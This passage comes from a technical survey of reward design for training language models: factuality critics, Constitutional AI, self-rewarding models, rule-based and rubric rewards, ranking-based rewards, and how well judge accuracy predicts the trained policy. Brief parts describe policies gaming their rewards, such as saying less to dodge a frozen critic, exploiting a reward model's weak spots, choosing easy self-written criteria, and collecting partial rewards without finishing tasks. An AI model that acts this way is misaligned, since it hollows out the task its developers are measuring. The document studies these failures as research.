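The idea behind this is that a text is free of errors exactly when its worst claim is correct. If R(c) is 1 when claim c is right and 0 when it is wrong, then requiring every claim to be right is the same as requiring

min R(c) = 1, taken over all the claims c.

A perfect critic would always find that minimum. Checking one claim at random would be much weaker, since a text with ten claims and two errors would pass 80% of the time. Unlike a critic that helps human labellers, this one does not have to explain the error or suggest a correction. The validator keeps the generator from being penalised when the critic flags a correct claim.

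Wu and colleagues trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with eight-sentence biographies. FactTune-FS checks every fact, while ArmoRM is a general reward model that does not check facts.

| Method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | FActScore | Validator calls in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
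| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed less than a fifth of the calls and did at least as well. FActScore served as the validator and also produced the final scores, so its errors could have raised them. The instruction to write a fixed number of sentences also limits the incentive to say less.

An experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B shows that some of that incentive remains. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, the generator learnt to avoid the errors that critic usually flagged. FActScore was slightly higher than with a critic that kept learning (0.825 against 0.817), but the biographies had only 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6. The validator mattered even more, since giving random verdicts lowered FActScore to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619.

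The same method works for programs, where the critic proposes a test that the code may fail. No list of tests can be complete, so choosing good tests matters more than reducing their number. RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on several coding benchmarks from 50.8% to 53.2%. A method that ran a fixed set of tests reached 52.3% and used about 40 times as many test runs.

### What the checks miss

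A drug trial summary that reports the benefits but leaves out the side effects can have a precision of 1.0. The omission would not lower its F1@K either, if the summary contains enough other facts. To detect omissions, a checker needs a list of what the text should contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds one by extracting facts from documents retrieved for the question, then measures how many of those facts the answer covers. Two methods use such lists in training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a factual checklist for each question in advance and adds a length penalty, while *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewards answers for covering the information in a rubric.

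True claims can also combine to give a false impression. Suppose a text says, "The company replaced its chief executive in May. Its profits doubled in June." Both sentences may be correct, but a reader will probably infer that the new executive caused the increase, and a checker that splits the text into separate claims doesn't test that inference. Shared names cause a similar problem in biographies. If a text credits one John Smith with a chemist's prize and a footballer's goals, a search can find support for each claim on a different man's page. GauntletScore has a separate check for causal claims, but Hobbs and Hinson switched it off for the benchmark, so their results don't measure how well that check works.

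Finally, the evidence may be wrong or incomplete. Wei and colleagues note that retrieved documents can contain false statements, and a checker that relies on them will mark a false claim as supported. Missing evidence is probably more common. When Amatya and colleagues checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers, and their ranking changed. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported.

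How a reward treats missing evidence affects what the policy learns about obscure subjects. VeriScore counts a claim without evidence as unsupported, so the policy loses reward for a true but poorly documented fact. Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, so an invented detail that no retrieved page mentions earns full reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping training questions for which they found fewer than three documents, but the policy is then not trained on the subjects where invented details are hardest to detect.

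## How do generative judgements drive reinforcement learning?

A factuality reward mainly measures whether a response agrees with the evidence, but most requests need other criteria. If a user wants help replying to an angry customer, someone has to decide what makes one reply better than another before a judge can apply that standard. Developers can then use the judgements to train a separate reward model, which scores the policy's responses, or use them directly as the reward. They have tried both since 2022.

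### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harm. Researchers wrote 16 short, somewhat ad hoc principles, which a language model applied in two stages.

In the first stage, a helpful chatbot answers prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. The chatbot produced four critiques and revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, which limited their contribution. Small models wrote less harmful revisions after a critique, but large models did almost as well without one.

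In the second stage, a judge receives the conversation, one principle and two responses labelled A and B, and the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become a training target. A separate preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) learns from these targets and from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. This model then supplies the reward, as in ordinary RLHF, so the judge never scores the policy's responses during reinforcement learning.

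Using the judge's probabilities as targets worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. But when the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were already close to 0 or 1, for the reason explained earlier. The researchers therefore limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without this limit, the policy learnt to give more extreme responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a target of 0.99 corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, while a target of 0.60 corresponds to only 0.41. The limit keeps the order of the two responses but loses most of the information about how far apart they are.

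The resulting policies almost never refused evasively, and crowdworkers found them significantly more harmless than policies trained with human labels. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method because the crowdworkers were told to prefer responses that engaged with a sensitive subject, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

### A policy that grades itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate reward model. The policy grades its own responses with a fixed prompt that awards up to five points, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It receives the request and one response, without a reference answer. Each round works as follows:

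1. A fixed chatbot writes new requests.
2. The policy writes four responses to each request and grades every response three times.
3. The responses with the highest and lowest average grades form a pair, unless they tie.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the new policy is the judge in the next round.

DPO uses only which response won, so the size of the gap between two grades has no effect beyond selecting the pair.

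Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B and first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the grading examples, and they kept those that ranked responses in the same order as people did. Over three versions of the policy, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The policy also got better at grading, although they expect this improvement to level off.

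Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, plausibly because a model that cannot tell a right solution from a wrong one produces unreliable training pairs for itself. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness by having the model judge individual steps.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

General criteria leave a lot to the judge's discretion, as vague instructions do for human annotators. In one OpenAI experiment, annotators ranking replies to users who mentioned self-harm favoured replies with a US hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the desired behaviour into small statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgemental language".

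Researchers write the statements. A grader model receives the conversation, the response and a description of what to look for, and the probability of "yes" becomes a number φ. The total reward is

R_total = R_rm + Σ w_i × φ_i,

where R_rm is the score of an ordinary reward model that has learnt only about helpfulness. This table works through a request the policy should refuse, with invented scores and with weights of +1 for refusing, −0.5 for judgemental language and −2 for complying.

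| Response | R_rm | Refuses | Judgemental | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provides the harmful material | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.97 | −0.42 |
| Refuses briefly and politely | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.44 |
| Refuses with a lecture | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The helpfulness model alone would have preferred the harmful response. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write responses of known quality to each prompt, such as one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that the total scores ranked these responses correctly. Researchers needed to label only 518 responses, which they used to tune the grader's prompts.

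The rules supply reward directly to the policy during PPO. Mu and colleagues argue that training a separate reward model on rule-based labels, as *Constitutional AI* did with its principles, can lose some of the detail in the rules.

On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the policy trained with rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a policy trained on human safety labels. It was as safe as that policy and refused far fewer harmless requests. Its lead over a policy trained only to be helpful, which scored 95.8, was small.

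### A rubric for every prompt

Rules about refusals apply to thousands of conversations, but a good answer to a medical question has to contain facts specific to that question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write a separate rubric for each prompt, with 7.5 criteria on average. The model writing the rubric is given a reference answer and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then scores responses against the rubric, and GRPO uses that score as the reward.

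They tested two ways of getting from a rubric to a number. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and a program computes

r = Σ w_j × c_j / Σ w_j,

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With a single criterion, "the answer is correct", this is the usual verifiable reward in mathematics. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10.

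One training question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (weighted 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. A response that does the calculation, uses the patient's data, interprets the test result and recommends the full 780 would score (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3)/5.3 = 0.38. One that recommends 150, explains why and warns about overcorrection, but leaves out the rest, would score (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5.3 = 0.49. The dangerous answer scores only 0.11 less than the safe one because a weighted sum lets several small merits offset a serious mistake. A judge that gives one overall grade can treat the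 dose as decisive, which may be why this method, implicit aggregation, worked better overall.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained on other HealthBench conversations. All the rubric rewards used implicit aggregation.

| Reward during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
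| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with training on plain grades, adding a reference answer or a rubric raises the HealthBench score by about eight points, and adding both raises it by twelve. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat grading against a reference, but here the difference is 0.3 points. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which gives policies trained on rubrics an advantage. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a more independent check, and training with rubrics beat training with plain grades there by up to 7% in relative terms.

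Several design choices mattered less than expected. In a separate comparison, the full rubrics scored 37.2%, and leaving out the pitfalls did not change this. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Covering a broad range of criteria therefore seems to matter more than weighting them carefully.

Rubrics can also help where answers are checkable. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that combined rubric rewards for open questions with verifiable rewards for closed ones and did better than with either alone. Another system uses rubrics to penalise spurious reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

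### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can become less useful as the policy improves. If every response in a GRPO group meets a criterion, such as giving the right dose, that criterion raises all the rewards equally and has no effect on the update. Much of the work from 2026 therefore updates the rubric during training.

*RARE* (2026) makes the smallest change, replacing only the criteria that no longer distinguish between responses. The judge then applies the new criteria to the same responses before the policy update, so the policy does not have to generate new responses.

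Other methods train a rubric writer. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates both the rubric writer and the policy within each training step, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) divides updates between the two according to how informative the rewards are. The similarly named *EvoRubric* (2026) uses one model as both the policy and the rubric writer. A model that writes its own criteria could choose easy ones, so a frozen copy of the original policy screens the criteria. A separate frozen grader then applies those that pass.

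*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compares the responses a policy generates with and without the rubric in its prompt. If the policy meets a criterion only with the rubric, it has the necessary ability but does not yet use it unprompted. A response's score is the sum of the weights of its merits and faults, with faults weighted negatively, divided by the total of the positive weights in the rubric. For example, if two merits are worth 5 and 3 and one fault is worth −2, a response with all three scores 6/8 = 0.75.

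These methods mostly change the criteria, and *EvoRS* (2026) points out that the procedures for scoring responses and combining the scores generally stay the same. Criteria that change during training also make the reward harder to interpret. The same response may earn 0.8 early in training and 0.5 later, so the reward curve no longer shows whether the policy is improving. A developer also needs a fixed test to measure improvement.

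| Method | Who writes the criteria | What the judge receives | What its output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | Researchers | A conversation, two responses and one principle | Trains a separate preference model |
| Yuan and colleagues | Researchers | A request, one response and five general criteria | Selects pairs for DPO |
| Mu and colleagues | Researchers | A conversation, one response and a statement to check | Adds to a reward model's score |
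| Gunjal and colleagues | A language model, for each prompt | A request, one response and the prompt's rubric | Rewards the policy directly |
| *EvoRubric* | The policy, during training | A response and the current criteria | Rewards the policy directly |

### Judges compare, but GRPO needs a number

Many generative judges learn to choose between two responses, but GRPO needs a reward for each response. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RRC* that this mismatch leaves much of the judges' ability unused.

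One study trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge on the same 40,500 human comparisons. The generative judge was much better at picking the preferred response on two benchmarks, but it had little advantage as a source of reward. With 3-billion-parameter judges, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval2 was 30.5% with the scalar model and 31.4% with the generative one. The benchmark comparison is not entirely even, because the generative judge also learnt from the explanations people had written for their choices.

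In this experiment, the reward was the judge's probability that a response was better than a reference response from the same policy. Such probabilities tend towards 0 or 1 once the judge has written a rationale. Wang and colleagues also trained a judge to grade single responses, and 88% of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

They set two requirements for a reward:

- *Order preservation*: a better response gets a higher reward.
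- *Margin awareness*: the difference between two rewards is proportional to the difference in quality.

The second requirement comes from how GRPO works. Suppose the reward is b × quality + d, with b above zero. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes d, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes b. The update is therefore the same as if the reward were the true quality. If the gaps between rewards are not proportional to the gaps in quality, some responses get too much weight in the update and others too little.

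In this example, the judge ranks four responses by comparing every pair. The table shows two versions of the reward, the number of wins and saturated probabilities, before and after GRPO's normalisation.

| Response | Wins | Normalised | Probability | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +1.34 | 0.99 | +0.59 |
| B | 2 | +0.45 | 0.99 | +0.59 |
| C | 1 | −0.45 | 0.98 | +0.56 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 0.02 | −1.73 |

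The wins average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.12, so A, with 3 wins, gets (3 − 1.5)/1.12 = 1.34. Using the probabilities as rewards teaches the policy to avoid responses like D but almost nothing about which of the other three is best. Using the wins teaches it to write more responses like A and fewer like C.

### From comparisons to rewards

Wang and colleagues turn comparisons into rewards in two ways. One is *self-competitive ranking*, in which the judge compares all the responses in a group with one another, and each response receives a reward for every comparison it wins. The judge can repeat each comparison and take a majority vote.

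A generative judge's preferences may be circular. Suppose that, in eight votes per pair, A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. If the reward is the number of pairs a response wins, all three responses get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them. The *Kemeny rule* instead chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Here it chooses A, B, C, which contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, while every other order contradicts at least ten.

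Finding the exact best ranking takes too long for large groups, so the algorithm settles the pair with the widest margin first. Here it fixes A above B and then B above C. This already places A above C, so it discards C's narrow win over A. Without this adjustment, the AlpacaEval2 win rate was 0.6 points lower with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points lower with an 8-billion-parameter one.

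Wang and colleagues claim that win counts satisfy both requirements, but it is doubtful that they satisfy the second. Once the algorithm has removed the cycles, four responses always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether A is slightly better than B or far better. If A, B and C are almost equally good, the saturated probabilities in the example are more accurate than the win counts.

The other method, *anchor-guided ranking*, can reflect unequal gaps between responses. A fixed reference policy generates a set of comparison responses, called *anchors*, in advance, and each new response earns a reward for every anchor it beats. If four responses beat 8, 7, 3 and 0 of eight anchors, their normalised rewards are +1.09, +0.78, −0.47 and −1.41. The top two rewards are now close together, and the third is much lower.

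The anchors come from a fixed policy so that the standard stays the same. If the current policy wrote them, they would improve during training, and the reward for an unchanged response would fall. But fixed anchors can become too easy, like the criteria in a fixed rubric. Once every response to a prompt beats all eight anchors, the rewards are equal and the policy stops learning from that prompt.

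Using anchors reduces the number of comparisons only if there are fewer than about half as many anchors as responses. Wang and colleagues present anchors as a way to save comparisons, and put the number of comparisons needed for self-competitive ranking of *m* responses on the order of *m* log *m*. However, their algorithm compares every pair, which takes *m*(*m* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for the groups of eight in their main experiments. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64.

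### What ranking adds

The table shows results for a policy that is based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reasons before it answers. The judge also has 8 billion parameters and reads only the final answers. AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2 measure how often a language model rates the policy's answer above one from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
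| No reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 6.4% | 38.8% | – |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 42.0% | 8.2 hours |
| Judge's probability, with rationale | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Judge's probability, no rationale | 35.1% | 8.0% | 43.6% | – |
| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7% | 9.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
| The same, with eight votes | 40.0% | 10.4% | 47.4% | 15.2 hours |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |
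| The same, with eight votes | 41.3% | 11.2% | 48.6% | 11.8 hours |

Wang and colleagues summarise their gains as a rise from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on ArenaHardV2. The two baselines come from different versions of the judge, one with a rationale and one without. The final figures also use eight votes per comparison. With a single vote, anchors already account for 3.6 of the 5.5 points on AlpacaEval2 and nearly all of the gain on ArenaHardV2.

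The ranking methods ask the judge more questions, which could by itself explain the improvement. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method the same number of judgements, using the 3-billion-parameter judge. The probability method then scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while self-competitive ranking scored 36.4% and anchors scored 35.8%. Comparing a response with several others therefore seems more useful than repeating a comparison with one reference. Averaging scored lowest here, although it worked well as a remedy for saturated probabilities when choosing mathematical solutions.

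The evidence has two limits. Wang and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint with the AlpacaEval2 procedure, which probably makes every method's results on that benchmark a little high. The second limit is that the judges they studied learn from pairs. DeepSeek-GRM learns to grade several responses at once and does not have the same mismatch, although its whole-number grades can tie.

### What laboratories report

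In an undated account of Claude's constitution, Anthropic writes that it uses the constitution's principles in two stages of Claude's training, first for critique and revision and then for AI feedback, which replaces human feedback on harmlessness. DeepSeek used generative judgements more directly in DeepSeekMath-V2, where the verifier's grade made up most of the prover's reward.

In a guide to reinforcement learning for agents, NVIDIA reports that it trained Nemotron 3 Super, an openly available model, with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, producing about 1.2 million attempts at tasks. NVIDIA uses "verifier" for anything that scores an attempt, including software tests, simulators, reward models and LLM judges, so the total of 21 does not show how much of the training depended on generative judges.

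NVIDIA's guide recommends using a program to check outputs wherever success can be checked that way, and human feedback or reward models for subtler preferences. It advises developers to start with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and to add partial rewards only for real progress. For a coding agent, it suggests 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing part of a test and 1.0 for finishing the task. If the partial rewards are added together, an agent can earn 0.6 without finishing. The guide warns that too many partial rewards can teach a model to collect them instead of doing the task. It also recommends that developers compare the scores of 50 to 100 outputs with their own judgement before training.

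### The cost of judging during training

A generative judge makes far fewer evaluations if it only labels data before reinforcement learning than if it supplies the reward during training. *Constitutional AI* needed one AI comparison for each of 182,831 prompts. A preference model trained with these comparisons then scored the policy's responses during reinforcement learning, which drew on almost 1.3 million prompts. A judge that supplies the reward directly has to evaluate every new group of responses.

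| Method | Judgements per prompt | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | 1 | Before reinforcement learning |
| Yuan and colleagues | 4 responses × 3 grades = 12 | Between rounds of DPO |
| Gunjal and colleagues, one grade per response | 16 | During training |
| Gunjal and colleagues, each criterion separately | 16 × 7.5 = 120 | During training |
| Wang and colleagues, self-competitive ranking | 28, or 224 with eight votes | During training |
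| Wang and colleagues, eight anchors | 64, or 512 with eight votes | During training |

Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts. One pass through it takes about 320,000 judgements if the judge gives each response a single grade, or about 2.4 million if it checks each criterion separately.

Training times in *RRC* rose much less than these counts did. Using eight votes multiplied the number of judgements by eight but added only 1.2 hours to training with anchors. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge on eight graphics processors and overlapped judging with the policy's updates, so judging rarely delayed the updates. Elapsed time doesn't measure how much hardware the judge needs, or explain why training with anchors was faster than self-competitive ranking despite needing more than twice as many comparisons.

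A smaller judge needs less compute for each judgement but may be less accurate. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the second largest 74.8%, even though each statement needed only a yes or no. Detailed criteria can make up for some of this difference. When Gunjal and colleagues used Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, replacing a plain grade with a rubric raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 percentage points, almost to the level achieved with larger judges.

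## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

The most direct way to compare judges is to train a policy with each one, but this costs too much to do often. Developers usually compare the judges' accuracy on a fixed set of responses whose correct ranking they know. Accuracy is a good guide only if the more accurate judge also trains the better policy, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### How benchmarks test a judge

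A benchmark for judges contains prompts, two or more responses to each prompt, and a label for the best response. The judge's accuracy is how often it picks that response. RM-Bench and JudgeBench both use pairs of responses. RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, while JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two responses. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests that people typed into a chatbot. Many other benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers use to grade policies, which can make a judge's score look more predictive than it is.

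The method of finding wrong responses varies by subject. For factuality, Malik and colleagues told some models to insert subtle errors and kept a response only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. For precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks the text.

The benchmark's Ties section has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be wider than the gaps among the right answers. If a judge gives "red" 9, "green" 5 and "brown" 4, the order is correct, but a policy trained on these scores gains more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

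### Scalar and generative judges on the benchmarks

The table gives selected RewardBench 2 results from June 2025, in per cent. "Focus" tests whether a judge detects that a response answers a slightly different request from the one given.

| Judge | Type | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
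| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | Generative | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | Generative | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

A scalar model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average score, ahead of much larger generative judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12 points higher than the scalar model on mathematics but 18 points lower on Focus, so the best choice depends on the kind of request. All of these models are now more than a year old.

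*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang et al., February 2026) reports that generative judges score highest on the other two benchmarks.

| Judge | Type | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with rationale rewards | Generative | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Principles-Qwen32B | Generative | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, prompted | Generative | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Generative | 72.5 | 59.8 |
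| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 70.5 | 65.0 |

These scores do not establish that generative judges now outperform scalar ones. The comparison includes only two scalar models, both from 2024, and the one in the table scores 8 points lower than the newer Skywork model on RewardBench 2.

Accuracy is also a poor way to distinguish among the strongest judges. Wang and colleagues tested 19 recent models on human preferences and found that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash were about equally accurate, but Flash gave substantially fewer of the human experts' reasons.

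### Do the scores predict the trained policy?

Frick, Li and colleagues introduced PPE, the benchmark of human choices and checkable answers described earlier, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They also ran the expensive experiment that such benchmarks are meant to replace. Nine reward models, none of them a prompted chatbot, each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's scores to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes.

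The best policy gained 38 Elo points over the original model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons against it. Four of the nine policies ended slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, so they were misleading for choosing among these reward models.

Accuracy on PPE's human choices was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues rated each reward model by a score near that of its weakest category rather than by its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. These correlations are rough because they come from only nine reward models.

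Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made more comparisons by using reward models in place of people. They trained ten reward models on the same preferences, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model took a turn as the reference evaluator while the other nine acted as imperfect judges. For each of the 90 combinations, they calculated

(J_judge − J_start) / (J_reference − J_start),

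where J is a policy's average score from the reference evaluator. If the policy starts at 2.0, reaches 5.0 when trained on the reference evaluator's own scores and reaches 3.5 when trained with the judge, the ratio is 0.5.

The rank correlation between a judge's accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for Best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore helped predict the outcome, but judges with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that judges with higher scores produced larger Best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

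How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on the test responses. For PPO, it predicted best when the test paired high-ranking responses with middling ones, while pairs of middling and poor responses worked better for Best-of-N. This is probably because PPO soon leads the policy to write mostly good responses, so the judge has to distinguish good from better. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two also raised the correlation between accuracy and PPO results from 0.64 to as much as 0.69.

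*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. Its reward models were classifiers for relevance, factuality and completeness, built on Longformer, an older model, so the finding may not apply to generative judges.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but most reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show how this can make a perfectly accurate reward model a poor choice. Suppose two judges score the same four responses:

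| Response | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Third best | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Second best | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Best | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Variance of the rewards | 0.000125 | 0.125 |

In basic policy-gradient training, the size of the update depends on how far each reward is from the average. Judge A's rewards are all within 0.015 of their average, so the policy barely changes. Judge B makes two mistakes but clearly favours the two better responses.

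Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance of the rewards for the same prompt, averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. Judge B's variance is 1,000 times Judge A's, so this minimum time is ten times as long with Judge A, other things being equal. The bound applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the judge's own reward.

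The variance also depends on the policy. A judge that detects only gross errors may separate a weak policy's responses well but give nearly equal scores to all of a strong policy's. The best judge for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for another.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models. They treated scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true quality of responses. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of these six and ArmoRM.

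| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early on, training on one imperfect reward model raised ArmoRM's scores faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

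After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the artificial sixth model, which has perfect accuracy but little variance, was included. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

High reward variance alone is not enough to train a better model. Among four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy tested. Policies trained with it gained the most by its own scores, but not the most in true quality.

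The argument is less direct for GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their spread. This turns Judge A's rewards into −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, which is a good training signal. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO, and ties and noise may be part of the reason. If all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO has no difference to enlarge. If a judge's score shifts by 0.02 between sampled rationales, GRPO enlarges this noise along with the real differences. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice.

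### Judges that reason against judges that only answer

These training experiments used reward models that give a number without a written judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) asked whether generative judges that reason before choosing train better policies than those that only answer "A" or "B". They knew from earlier work, including studies by Frick, Wen and Kim and their colleagues, that accuracy can be a poor guide to training results. They tested the judges on creative writing, where no program can check the answer, and used Qwen3 models throughout.

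1. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It answers without reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.
2. The reference evaluator labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories. Judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learnt from these labels. The answer-only judges had supervised training on the verdict, while the reasoning judges trained with GRPO and earned a reward for a correct verdict.
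3. Each judge trained a policy through *online DPO*, in which the current policy keeps writing new pairs of responses for the judge to compare. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and training skipped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out.
4. Every ten steps, the reference evaluator compared samples of the policy's stories with others, which gave the policy an Elo rating.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed pairs at every size, but the answer-only judges usually trained the better policy. The table shows how much higher the policy's best rating was with the answer-only judge.

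| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only advantage at the peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
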